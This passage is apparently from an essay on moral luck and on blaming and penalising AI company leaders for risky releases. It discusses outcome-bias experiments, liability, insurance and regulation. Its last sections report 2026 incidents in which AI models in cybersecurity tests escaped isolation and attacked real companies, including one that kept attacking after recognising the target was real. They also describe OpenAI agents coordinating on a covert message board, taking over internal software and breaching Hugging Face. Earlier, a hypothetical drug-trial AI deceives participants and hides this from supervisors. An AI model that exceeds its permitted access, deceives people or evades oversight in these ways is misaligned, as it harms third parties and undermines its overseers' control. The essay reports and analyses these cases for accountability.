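Aiyer and colleagues also asked participants whether people *should* consider the outcome when evaluating decisions. Among those who said no, the gap was still 0.64 standard deviations. This is the hardest finding to explain for anyone defending the participants, because these people seem to have broken a rule they accept.

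However, participants said whether the outcome should matter after they had rated the decision, and their answers varied with the outcome they had read about. Those who read about a success and said the outcome shouldn't matter may have differed from those who read about a failure and said the same, which could have made the gap look bigger or smaller than it was. The estimate is also imprecise, with a margin of error from 0.21 to 1.08. That whole range is above zero, so the outcome probably swayed at least some people who thought it shouldn't.

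The outcome also affected other answers, including how responsible participants thought the decision-maker was and whether they thought most people would have made the same choice. The second effect could matter a good deal to an AI leader, because a natural defence after a disaster is that any sensible person in her position would have gone ahead, and the disaster itself may make people less inclined to believe that.

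### Seeing one case or both

Baron and Hershey's students each saw both successes and failures, and some said they gave a decision the same rating both times because they remembered their earlier answer. In their replication, Aiyer and colleagues showed each person only one outcome. This is closer to ordinary life, in which the public sees the disaster and never hears about the near-identical release that went well. The effects were larger than in the original, where they ranged from 0.21 to 0.53, but the two designs measure the gap in different ways, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable.

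Kneer and Machery's experiments on moral luck focused on the difference between judging two agents together and judging one alone. Participants who compared a lucky and an unlucky agent tended to blame both equally. Those who saw only one agent blamed him more if he was unlucky, mainly because they took the harm as a sign that he had been negligent. If that explanation is right, most people don't believe in resultant moral luck when they think about it directly. They think blame should depend on negligence, and they use the harm to estimate it.

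The side-by-side judgement may not be the correct one, even though the person making it has more information and can see that only luck separates the two cases. People who rate two nearly identical stories in a row may guess what the experimenter is testing, or just want to look consistent. A believer in resultant moral luck might also object that the comparison draws attention to what the two agents share and away from the dead child.

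People don't always ignore luck when they compare, either. In *Hiding Behind Machines*, Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2021) had 149 people in a German university laboratory each solve ten logic puzzles. Each participant then chose whether their own answers or an agent's would determine another participant's pay. For some the agent was another person in the room, and for others it was a computer program that made as many mistakes as the people did. The experimenters drew one of the ten answers at random, and the other participant earned extra money if it was correct.

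Before learning what had actually happened, the person whose pay was at stake decided how much to add to or take from the chooser's earnings in each possible situation, up to 40 units (worth €4). The situations were set out together on one screen. These were the average rewards:

| Who did the task | After success | After failure |
|---|---|---|
| Chooser, when the agent was a person | 20.3 | 7.3 |
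| Another person | 20.9 | 8.3 |
| Chooser, when the agent was a machine | 23.8 | 8.5 |
| Machine | 27.0 | 13.0 |

Rewards were 13 to 15 units higher for success than for failure in every row. A wrong answer was some evidence that the chooser was bad at the puzzles when he did them himself. But when he handed the task to an agent, he had no control over which answer the experimenters drew or whether it was right. People could see both possible outcomes and still rewarded him about twice as much or more for a success.

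This doesn't necessarily conflict with Kneer and Machery's finding. The participants were giving money to someone whose choice had just affected their own pay, and it is natural to be more generous after a win. They may have felt grateful without thinking that the lucky chooser deserved more credit. Similarly, people who blame an AI company after a disaster might be expressing anger about what they have lost rather than a considered view of what its leader deserves.

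### Was it foreseeable?

In the heart case, participants were told the risk. The public usually isn't, so people have to work out after the event how likely the harm had been. Hindsight bias distorts that estimate by making the harm seem easier to foresee than it was. Outcome bias is a different mistake, in which people judge a decision more harshly because it went badly, even if they know exactly what the odds were.

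Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski tested this in a legal setting. They asked some people whether a city should pay for a precaution against a possible flood, and asked others, after a flood, whether the city had been negligent in not taking the precaution. The second group was more likely to conclude that the precaution had been necessary. Markus Kneer and Izabela Skoczeń later found a similar effect in judgements about individuals. People who learned of a harmful result thought the harm had been more probable, which led them to see more negligence and assign more blame.

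Not every such change of mind is a bias. In the example with the leader and the critic, someone who starts out undecided should put the risk at 10.5%, the average of their two estimates. After a disaster she should raise it to about 19%, since the critic is now very likely to be right. But she would be wrong to conclude that the leader ought to have put the risk at 19% on the day of the release. The evidence available then, before the disaster, supported 10.5%, and a fair judge would hold the leader to that.

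"It was dangerous" and "it was obviously dangerous" sound almost the same in conversation, and a witness at an inquiry could move from the first claim to the second without noticing. A written estimate from before the release would make this harder. If the critic did say 20% at the time and gave his reasons, the leader can't claim that nobody saw the danger. If every expert she consulted said 1%, her accusers can't claim that it was obvious.

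### Blaming the machine

An AI disaster also gives people something other than the leader to blame. Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, recruited 614 Americans online and kept the answers of 513. Each read a story in which "Jarvis" manages a farming company's potato fields and uses a fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Depending on the version, Jarvis was an employee, a subcontracting company or a robot able to make its own decisions, and either knew about the pollution or didn't. The outcome depended on luck with the weather. In a dry season many local people fell seriously ill, while in a rainy one the fertiliser washed away and nobody did.

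Whether Jarvis knew had the largest effect on blame. Leaving aside the variation that other factors explained, it accounted for about 22% of the variation, and whether people fell ill accounted for about 0.2%. The second figure is misleadingly low because it averages over cases in which illness had opposite effects on blame.

When Jarvis was a person or a company and didn't know about the pollution, people blamed him more if the season was dry. When he did know, the weather made no significant difference. This fits the idea that people use harm to infer what they don't know. If Jarvis knew what the fertiliser would do, his state of mind is already clear. If he didn't, seeing the harm may make people wonder whether he should have, though Stuart and Kneer did not ask participants about negligence.

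This pattern could favor AI leaders who avoid learning about risks. The public might blame a leader who read the warnings and released the system anyway about equally whether or not harm followed. A leader who deliberately avoided reading them would face serious blame only if harm followed, so her ignorance would protect her when she was lucky. An inquiry into what leaders chose not to find out would remove that advantage.

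The effect was reversed for the robot, which people blamed less when its fertiliser made people ill than when it did no harm. Stuart and Kneer suggest that after serious harm, people may feel the need to find a human who is really responsible. Or they may see blame as a way to teach a lesson, and think that after a disaster the lesson should go to the humans behind the robot. Stuart and Kneer add that training robots by blaming them could teach them to prefer the more harmful option.

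The finding needs confirming. The 513 participants were split into twelve groups, so only about 43 people read each version of the story. When the robot knew about the pollution, the p-value for the difference was 0.047, meaning that if there were no real difference, chance would produce a gap at least that big about one time in 21. When the robot didn't know, the p-value was 0.078, which is above the usual cutoff of 0.05.

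In all four situations, people blamed the company in the story about as much as the employee. So corporate leaders shouldn't assume that the public will hold no one responsible for a company's decision. But the company, Jarvis Ltd, spread the fertiliser. The experiment did not test how much people would blame a company that had built the robot, which is the position of an AI company whose model does harm.

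The laboratory experiment with the puzzles comes a little closer to that position because it measured how people treat someone who hands a task to a machine. After a failure, choosers who had relied on the machine got higher rewards than those who had relied on themselves (p = 0.041). Choosers who had relied on another person got no significant benefit. Feier and colleagues conclude that people may be able to shed blame more easily by delegating to machines than to other people.

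That would give leaders a bad incentive if it holds up. A chief executive could let an AI system approve its successor's release and expect people to judge her more gently afterwards. She would have at least as much control over the outcome as if she had asked a deputy, so it is hard to see why she should deserve less blame. But the evidence is thin. The gap was 4.4 units with the machine and 1.0 with the person, while individual rewards varied by more than 20 units around their averages. The choosers didn't seem to be trying to exploit the difference, since they were not significantly more likely to delegate to a machine than to a person. The sessions also took place in 2019, when few participants could have had much experience of AI systems that make decisions.

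### What experiments can settle

These researchers can't establish what people deserve by counting answers. Stuart and Kneer acknowledge that even if most people blame a robot, that doesn't settle whether a robot can be to blame. They ask anyway, partly because mistaken blame can have moral and legal consequences if enough people share it. An AI leader's career may depend on what the public thinks she deserves, whether or not the public is right.

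Calling this effect a "bias" assumes that decisions should be judged by the ex ante standard. Aiyer and colleagues say that an unbiased judge would use only the information available to the decision-maker at the time. An objectivist about rightness would say that the operation that failed *was* the wrong decision, and that people who lowered their ratings were correct to do so. The scale doesn't help to separate the two views, because its lowest point combines "incorrect", which describes the act, with "inexcusable", which describes the person. An objectivist who accepted the first word but rejected the second would have no obvious rating to choose.

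Experiments can still weaken arguments that rely on what people feel, as Michael Moore's does. If much of the extra blame comes from a belief that the unlucky person was more careless, even though the story was written so that he wasn't, that part of the reaction rests on a mistake and can't support Moore. Any extra blame that remains after people correct the mistake might support him. In the heart case there was little room for a mistake about the odds, and the gap was still large. Two accounts predict those ratings. Moore could say that the participants were responding to something real about bad outcomes, and his opponents could say that people find it hard to keep sadness about a failed operation out of their judgement of the decision to have it.

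People who said outcomes shouldn't matter but still let them affect their judgments are more open to criticism, because they failed to meet their own standard. The same is true of anyone who blames an unlucky leader more when seeing her case alone, but then sees a lucky leader's case beside it and says that both deserve the same. These judgments are incompatible, so that person has to withdraw one. The data can't show which, though most people who notice the conflict will probably feel that they should give up the judgment they made with less information.

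Members of an inquiry into a famous disaster will already know how it ended, and telling them to forget it is unlikely to work. But investigators could take the records of several releases by different companies, some that went badly and some that went well, remove the names and everything dated after the launch, and ask outside experts who don't recognise the cases to rate how well each leader decided. If the experts rate the decision that ended in disaster about the same as the others, the inquiry would have good reason to distrust its own harsher view of the leader. If they rate it worse, hindsight can't explain their rating.

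## Whether to penalise harm or the taking of risk

An inquiry could conclude that an unlucky leader deserves no more blame than a lucky one and still recommend penalising only the unlucky one. Penalties also exist to discourage dangerous choices and to pay for damage, and penalising people only when harm occurs may serve those purposes better than trying to catch everyone who takes a risk.

### Why courts wait for harm

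Negligence law already makes liability depend on harm. Someone who sues for negligence has to show that the defendant was careless and that the carelessness caused a loss. If a builder leaves a loose slate on a roof and it never falls, the people who walked underneath have no claim. Liability for harm is also easier to enforce, because victims have evidence and a motive to present it, whereas catching every careless act would require inspecting every roof.

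These reasons don't explain why courts punish attempted murder less than murder, since an attempt is already a crime and prison doesn't compensate anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who asked why an accidental failure should lighten the punishment of someone who may be just as dangerous and just as wicked. The Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a pattern for state legislatures, is mostly consistent with his view and puts an attempt in the same grade as the completed crime. But for the gravest crimes, including murder, it ranks an attempt one grade lower. The drafters doubted that a heavier penalty for failing would deter many people, because anyone who attempts a murder expects to succeed.

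### A lottery in disguise

David Lewis made the best-known attempt to defend punishing successful crimes more than failed ones, though he doubted that the practice was just. In *The Punishment That Leaves Something to Chance*, he imagines Dee and Dum, who each shoot at an enemy with equal malice and effort. Dee kills his victim and Dum misses. Lewis rejects the usual reasons for punishing Dee more. The harsher punishment doesn't deter more crime, because nobody chooses separately whether an attempt will succeed. Success is also only weak evidence of a wholehearted attempt, and he argues that we wouldn't sentence people by age even if older criminals were on average more wholehearted than younger ones. The same objection applies to punishing AI leaders for disasters on the ground that careless leaders cause more of them.

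Lewis then proposes a better defence. Suppose a court sentenced everyone who attempts murder to the same risk of death he imposed on his victim. A man whose shot had an 80% chance of killing would draw from eight short straws and two long ones, and a short straw would mean execution. Lewis changes this lottery one step at a time. First, an official draws the straws before the trial, and the winners get a short prison sentence so that people take the trial seriously. Next, a re-enactment of the crime replaces the straws, and the criminal loses if the stand-in victim dies. Finally, the court drops the re-enactment and uses the original crime instead, so the criminal loses if the real victim died. That is roughly the present law, and Lewis thinks no step made the lottery less just. On this view, Dee and Dum got the same punishment, a risk of death, and Dee, whose victim died, lost the draw.

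Lewis asks whether it is fair to punish people by lottery, and has two speakers, "Yes" and "No", debate the question. Yes says that we accept lotteries as equal treatment when we share out other burdens, and that criminals, unlike some soldiers, volunteer for the risk. No says that two equally guilty people deserve to suffer equally, yet the lottery puts only one of them to death. Lewis thinks Yes argues better, but he suspects that "truth and justice are still somehow on the side of 'No'" and concludes that the practice is probably unjust, although he can't explain why.

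Lewis's defence of the penal lottery fits AI leaders less well than it fits gunmen. Dum goes to prison for a while, but a reckless leader whose release goes well usually gets no penalty and may get rich. Dee put one life at risk and risked losing his own, while a leader who takes a 5% risk of killing thousands faces a 5% chance of losing her job, her money or at worst her freedom. Lewis's lottery also applies only to the guilty. Penalising every leader whose model did harm would punish some who had done nothing wrong, so the law needs a test of fault.

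### Judging the risk after the harm

The American judge Learned Hand set out a famous test for negligence in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour and sank while the man who should have been aboard was ashore. Under this test, a person is negligent if she omits a precaution whose burden, B, is less than the probability of the harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L. Suppose a safeguard would cost a company $50 million and would cut the risk of a $10 billion disaster from 5% to 1%. The safeguard would reduce expected losses by 0.04 × $10 billion = $400 million, so leaving it out would be negligent. If it cost $500 million, leaving it out would not be negligent.

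This is a version of the expected-effect standard, because it weighs the risk as it stood before the accident. But a court applies it only once somebody has suffered a loss. Luck therefore doesn't decide whether a leader was negligent, but it does decide whether anybody asks. (It may also colour the answer, since judges who know that the barge sank are prone to hindsight.)

The best practical argument for penalising harm is that it gives companies a financial reason to take precautions without any official having to know the risk in advance. Suppose a $50 million safeguard would cut the chance of a $10 billion harm from 5% to 1%. If the company must pay for the harm it causes, the safeguard lowers its expected bill from $500 million to $100 million. A company that cared only about money would therefore install it, even though 19 out of 20 companies that left it out would never pay anything.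 A $10 billion bill gives the company the right incentive on the day of the decision, although it may look out of proportion to the fault when a rival that left out the same safeguard owes nothing.

### When the company cannot pay

The argument depends on the company being able to pay for whatever damage it does. Suppose instead that a disaster would cost $10 trillion, that the company could pay at most $1 trillion before going bankrupt, and that releasing a model raises the probability of the disaster by three percentage points.

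| | For everyone | For the company |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a disaster | $10 trillion | $1 trillion |
| Expected cost of the added risk | $300 billion | $30 billion |
| Gain from release | $100 billion | $100 billion |
| Balance | −$200 billion | +$70 billion |

The company gains by releasing the model, but society as a whole loses. The company's column would stay the same even if the disaster cost $100 trillion or courts could award higher damages, because the company cannot pay more than it has.

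A trillion dollars is a generous assumption. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) estimates that commercial insurers could cover at most about $20 billion. Based on companies' finances in mid-2025, he thought Alphabet or Microsoft could absorb a $20 billion judgment but many AI start-ups probably could not. For OpenAI and Anthropic, it would depend on whether investors put in more money. Those companies have grown a great deal since then, but the possible disasters have also become larger.

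Trout came to doubt that this was the main problem, which surprised him. He thinks Sam Altman and Elon Musk would not behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash in case of an accident, because they are racing for a prize they regard as enormous. If he is right, the table overstates how carefully these leaders weigh even the costs they would bear.

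Penalties for harm can also lead a careful company to make the more dangerous choice. In the earlier example, releasing a model that had tested well carried a 1% risk of disaster and holding it back carried 2%, because customers might turn to a worse rival. If the company is liable only for disasters its own model causes, it pays nothing when it holds the model back, so liability favours holding it back. In principle the rival's own liability should make it more careful, but that won't help if the rival is bankrupt or based in a country that ignores foreign judgments.

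### Making leaders share the losses

One response is to make decision-makers bear some of the harm they risk causing others, as Taleb and Sandis (2013) argue in *The Skin In The Game Heuristic for Protection Against Tail Events*. They cite Hammurabi's code, under which a builder was put to death if a house he had built collapsed and killed its owner. The builder knows where he cut corners, but an inspector may never find out.

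Bonuses are dangerous when managers don't share in the losses. Suppose a manager collects a bonus every year until the first loss. With a 10% chance of a loss each year, he can expect nine bonuses first, and with a 1% chance he can expect 99. The size of the loss doesn't affect how many bonuses he collects, so he does better by swapping frequent small losses for a rare enormous one. His record will look excellent until that loss happens.

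Taleb and Sandis side with the control principle about blame. They say a reckless driver who kills nobody has acted as badly as one who kills a pedestrian. They want risk-takers to share losses in order to change behaviour and to remove bad risk-takers, as crashes eventually remove bad drivers from the road.

That filter works only if the system survives the leader's mistakes. If her first serious mistake kills millions, removing her afterwards is too late. If it would kill everyone, she already has her own life at stake, yet leaders who believe in such a danger have gone on building AI. Taleb and Sandis call the rule necessary but perhaps not sufficient, and cite evidence that overconfident chief executives who invest heavily in their own companies take more risk. The threat of personal ruin could also drive cautious people out of the job and leave it to those who never think it will happen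 to them.

Even so, it seems right to stop leaders from keeping gains that depended on hidden danger. A company could hold back most of a leader's shares for ten years and cancel them if investigators found that she had concealed a serious risk, even if no disaster had occurred.

### Making insurers set a price

If a company must buy insurance before it releases a model, an insurer has to estimate the risk and charge for it in advance. Leaders who take the same risk then pay the same premium, whether or not harm follows. But as a comment in the Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) says, insurance is unlikely to make companies bear their costs unless they are also liable for harm, since a company that owes nothing for harm has nothing to insure.

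Trout, who works for a company that underwrites AI risks, wants to require only a few leading developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through a mutual, an insurer that its members own. They could not insure themselves through a subsidiary. American nuclear operators already have such a mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) credits with an important part in the industry's self-regulation. Members have a reason to watch one another because each pays for the others' accidents.

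Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, expect much less from insurers. Insurers have sold cover against cyberattacks for more than two decades, but they often set premiums by a customer's revenue or industry because they can't tell who is well protected. They rely on questionnaires, partly because they fear annoying customers with closer checks. A wave of ransomware attacks in 2019 and 2020 surprised them, and they doubled or tripled many premiums. The help they gave customers included lawyers who kept damaging facts out of later lawsuits. Insurers would have even less experience with AI catastrophes.

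At the moment insurers seem keener to leave the AI market. CSIS, a Washington think tank, writes in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) that state regulators have approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI damage from company policies, and that OpenAI can reportedly get only about $300 million of cover.

A government could set the price instead. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposes that developers pay a compulsory fee for each large training run, based on risk estimates from a survey that rewards experts for honest answers. The fees would help to fund safety research. In the $10 trillion example, a fee equal to the expected damage would be $300 billion, and the company would drop a release that earned it $100 billion. But if experts put the added risk anywhere from 0.5 to 12 points, as in the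 earlier example, the fee could be anything from $50 billion to $1.2 trillion, and at the low end the company would still go ahead. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) also warns that state-backed compensation can leave the public with the losses while companies keep the profits.

### Charging for the disaster that nearly happened

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, would use smaller accidents, which companies can pay for, to penalise them for risking catastrophes they couldn't pay for. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) imagines an AI system running a drug trial. It struggles to recruit people, so it deceives and coerces them and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, $10 million in all. The court also finds that deploying such a system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, an expected loss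 of $2 billion. Weil would have the company pay that too, as punitive damages of $20 million to each participant.

He would combine this with strict liability, under which victims need not prove carelessness. Weil notes in *Your AI Breaks It?* that the law already applies strict liability to people who blast with dynamite or keep tigers.

Trout objects that no court has used punitive damages like this, and that doing so may breach the constitutional right to due process. He thinks juries would guess at the link between a small harm and a catastrophe, and that companies might gain more by spending on good lawyers than on safety. Weil accepts that the law would have to change, which legislation could do. American courts generally require malice or recklessness before awarding punitive damages, and they dislike awards many times larger than the compensation, whereas the award here is 200 times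 larger. Weil replies to the worry about guessing that any policy for reducing AI risk depends on some estimate of it, and that a jury has an advantage over a regulator because it has seen how the system failed.

The $2 billion award matches the expected damage only if every such deployment leads to a lawsuit. If one in ten does, companies pay an average of $200 million for $2 billion of expected damage. Courts could make up the difference by multiplying the award by ten, but a company that caused a $10 million injury would then owe $20 billion, which it might also be unable to pay.

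Weil concedes that his plan fails if warning accidents are rare. In a discussion of his *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he also accepts that companies might learn to prevent the small accidents without making the large ones much less likely. He would therefore limit the extra damages to cases where the same precautions guard against both. That limit seems right, but the jury would also have to estimate whether the precautions are the same.

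Under Weil's plan, which of the two leaders is penalised would still depend on luck. Two companies may deploy equally deceptive systems, and only the one whose system hurts somebody pays. But penalties would be more frequent and smaller, and there would be enough money to pay them. A near miss is also much better evidence of danger than a year without incidents, so those who pay would more often be those who took the larger risk.

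### Rules that need no harm

Weil was answering Matthew van der Merwe and two colleagues, who think lawsuits should mostly fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. Regulators can fine a company whose model has hurt nobody, just as police fine drivers for speeding on an empty road.

The European Union's AI Act allows fines on providers of general-purpose models that break its rules, including those on assessing and reducing serious risks. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of $50 billion could be fined up to $1.5 billion. The power to impose these fines was due to start in August 2026. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* reports that the European Commission has withdrawn a measure aimed at harm itself, the proposed AI Liability Directive, which was meant to help people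 injured by AI.

California and New York have chosen smaller fines. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, makes large developers report their risks and safeguards. Schwarcz and Wolff note that it limits penalties to $1 million, even for incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. They approve of the emphasis on reporting, because the reports would supply the data that cyber insurers lacked. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also relies on safety plans and incident reports, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Another California law applies after harm has occurred, and stops companies that developed or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit by arguing that the system acted on its own.

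A $1 million fine won't stop a release worth $100 billion. These laws can still matter if they put facts on record that a court, an insurer or a newspaper can use. Companies write their own reports, but Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits, which can test whether the reports are true. The White House accord that six technology companies signed in September 2026 covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. It is voluntary, so breaking it carries no penalty of its own.

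Fining people for taking risks treats the lucky and unlucky alike, which should meet the objection, discussed by Lewis, that punishment shouldn't depend on luck. But officials must then know what counts as dangerous before anything has gone wrong. Speed is easy to measure, but there is no comparable measure of how dangerous an AI model is. Regulators therefore penalise what they can see, such as a missing report or a skipped test, and a company can file every report and run every required test and still have a dangerous model. Weil adds that rules make companies adopt known precautions but give them little reason to look for new ones, while strict liability does give them a reason.

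It makes sense to penalise both harm and risk-taking, because the two kinds of penalty fail in different cases. Damages work for harms that a company can pay for and a court can trace, but they come too late for a $10 trillion disaster. A rule that stops the release is the only one of these tools that doesn't depend on the company being able to pay or on anyone surviving to sue.

### Should public blame work like law?

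A legislature can make the unlucky company pay more without claiming that it is guiltier. But to blame someone is to say that she deserves it, so if we blamed the unlucky leader more only to frighten other leaders, we would be saying something about her that we did not believe. Lewis noticed that when a gunman's victim dies, people easily mistake his heavier sentence for a sign of greater guilt, because the death is both the harm he did and the way he loses the lottery.

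Blaming leaders only after harm occurs is also a weak deterrent. A leader who releases an AI system with a 5% risk of disaster faces a 5% chance of disgrace and a 95% chance of praise. A disaster that kills a thousand people would already destroy her reputation, so she has no more to lose if it kills a million, just as the company with $1 trillion can lose no more than that.

If lucky and unlucky risk-takers deserve equal blame, we still have to decide how severe it should be. Henning Jensen's argument implies that we can't treat every risk-taker as harshly as we now treat those who cause disasters. But if we treated the unlucky as gently as we now treat the lucky, we would hardly blame recklessness at all. A level of blame in between seems fair, which would mean being much angrier than we usually are about reckless AI releases that turn out well.

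The public shares one of the courts' reasons for waiting until harm occurs, since it seldom hears about a risk until somebody is hurt. But once a disaster has exposed a missing safeguard, reporters and legislators can ask every other company whether it left out the same one. A leader who left it out knowing as much as the leader whose model caused the disaster deserves the same blame, even if her own model never hurt anybody.

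## How the standards judge AI decisions of 2025 and 2026

In 2026 several AI companies found that they had left out much the same safeguard but caused different amounts of harm. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google had all hired Irregular, a Tel Aviv firm that tests how well AI models can break into computer systems. During Irregular's tests, models from all four companies reached the open internet and entered the systems of real organisations. OpenAI also had a far more serious incident on its own machines, when its models attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

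Companies run such tests with some safeguards switched off to learn what a model can do before they release it, which is a good reason to run them. The disputed decisions are about how carefully the companies isolated the tests and how they responded when something went wrong.

### One contractor, four companies

The fullest account of the shared mistake is Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Claude models were playing attackers in fictional scenarios and had been told they had no internet access. The connection was open because Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other and neither had checked. One exercise used an invented company whose name matched a real website, and the model attacked the real company, reaching a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, a model published malicious software that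 ran on 15 real systems. In the third, a model broke into a company that had nothing to do with the exercise.

Meta's model also entered the systems of a real company that shared its name with a fictitious one, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). An unnamed source told Mann that the model changed the company's internal systems (*A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*). Google's Gemini entered the systems of three companies in May, but Google says the model stopped each time before doing further damage. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports an OpenAI case that closely resembled Anthropic's.

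The companies seem to have been careless in almost the same way. Irregular says that Google's problem was the same one that affected the others. Meta and Google have published much less than Anthropic, so outsiders know more about Anthropic's faults, but this doesn't show that it had more of them. It is unclear how the misunderstanding arose. A source told Axios that the test environment had internet access to make the tests realistic. If Irregular had told the companies about this access in writing, they were careless to overlook information they already had. If they had asked for a sealed environment and Irregular left it open, more of the fault is Irregular's.

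Six of the 141,006 test runs that Anthropic reviewed, or about one in 23,500, led to a break-in. That risk is tiny for a single run but not for a programme of that size.

Some of the difference in harm was luck, since whether an invented name belongs to somebody is a matter of chance, rather like whether a child runs into the road. But some of it came from the models, which the companies had trained. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.7, the oldest of its models in the three incidents, recognised that it was attacking a real company and carried on, while the newest, a research model, stopped. Google's leaders deserve some credit for the smaller harm if the company deliberately trained Gemini to stop in such situations and checked that it did, but they were lucky if they only discovered afterwards that it had stopped.

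### What OpenAI's staff had seen

In late May a team at OpenAI noticed an agent, a model that acts by itself over many steps, using an improvised message board to communicate with others. The team also saw agents reaching the internet when they were not supposed to. According to OpenAI's technical report, an alarm on 27 June led security staff to a test whose agents were using the message board and moving through the network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July OpenAI found that agents had taken control of the software behind the message board. It took the software offline, made repairs and resumed testing on 7 July.

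Between 11 and 13 July the agents got into Hugging Face's production systems, where they ran code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories. About 700 agents took part, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which METR carried out with the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

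OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for the July response did not know about the message board or understand its significance. It concedes in its technical report that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. But OpenAI had those signals before it resumed testing, and its own staff had described the message board on 27 June. A judge who ignores the attack can still take all of this into account. Hindsight is a better defence for not foreseeing the attack, since staff who saw agents swapping notes inside the company may not have expected them to attack another company.

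California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and says that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. Officials wrote this four months after the attack, when the outcome was known, and no court has yet tested these claims. The state's best evidence is what OpenAI recorded in May and June, while the best evidence for OpenAI is that it repaired the damage it understood.

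OpenAI replied in a statement to CBS News, reported in *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has found. This is a fair point about Irregular's tests, but no other company is known to have resumed testing days after finding that its agents had taken over part of its own systems. The complaint also says that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of its agents and had made only 27 public. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* cautions that this does not mean 80 successful attacks, and the total also depends on how hard OpenAI looked for incidents.

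It is harder to say how much of this to blame on OpenAI's most senior people. *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026) reports that Senator Josh Hawley called the leadership's decisions "reckless". Alabama's attorney general named Sam Altman in the title of his investigation. OpenAI's publications suggest that some people at the company knew about the danger and the people deciding did not. A chief executive has to answer for that, but recklessness usually means knowing about a risk and taking it anyway. The charge would be much stronger if an email showed that a senior executive knew about the escapes before 7 July. The METR and Redwood investigators could not settle this, because they spent their six days at OpenAI studying the agents and the company's own investigation was outside their remit.

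### Verdicts on the test incidents

Judged by what happened, OpenAI did worst and Google probably best, with Anthropic and Meta in between. Nobody died, and Hugging Face said that the only customer content the agents opened was five datasets that appeared to be linked to the tests. Someone who judges only by outcomes would treat the affair as fairly minor. The Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) rejects that attitude in a letter about Meta's incident, arguing that the country cannot wait for "a more consequential incident" before it sets standards for testing. The ranking could still change, because Anthropic had not managed to reach one of the three organisations when it published its account, and that organisation may have suffered more than anyone knew.

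The expected-effect standard compares each test with the same test in a checked environment. Checking would have taken little effort, so the four companies made much the same mistake. Google's choice was no better than the others' unless it had good reason beforehand to expect its model to stop. OpenAI's decision to resume testing was worse, because the company already knew that agents had broken through its controls. That judgement would be less harsh if records showed that OpenAI's engineers had sound reasons to think the repairs would hold.

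On the counterfactual standard, any of the four could have prevented its incident with Irregular by checking the connection. OpenAI could almost certainly have prevented the July attack by waiting longer, though waiting might only have postponed an attack. According to the complaint, an agent escaped from a training run on 20 September, after OpenAI had strengthened its security, and the run continued for another two hours although the company detected the escape within minutes.

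Anthropic searched its records because OpenAI had disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. If OpenAI had stopped its test in June, Anthropic might have gone on testing stronger models with the connection open, and something worse might have happened. If so, the attack did some good, and a strict counterfactual judge would also, awkwardly, have to count that in OpenAI's favour, although nobody at OpenAI intended it.

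The reasoning standard separates the companies most clearly, because it applies to each decision they made. Anthropic prepared carelessly and then responded well. It stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day it found suspicious records, and four days later it notified Irregular and the organisations it could reach. But the earliest incidents, in April, had gone unnoticed for about three months.

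Google notified the authorities but said nothing publicly until *The Wall Street Journal* reported the break-ins in September. It told reporters that it had not needed to announce them because its safety checks had worked as intended, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). This is a weak reason, because a model that enters three companies before stopping has had a near miss, and other companies needed to know about it. How much Google's silence mattered depends on when Google found out. Irregular says that it told all the affected companies in late July. If Google already knew in May, it could have warned the others two months earlier, possibly before some of the later break-ins, and its silence may then be the hardest to justify, even though it did the least harm.

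### Building something that might kill everyone

Most of the people who ran those tests did not expect them to hurt anyone. Some AI developers keep building more powerful models while saying that this could cause human extinction.

When Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, he accused AI labs of gambling with people's lives. He had spent three years training models there and at OpenAI. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he said the labs' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, though he did not call it fake. He said researchers saw the hazards and carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped. He also thought private companies should not be making such a decision alone.

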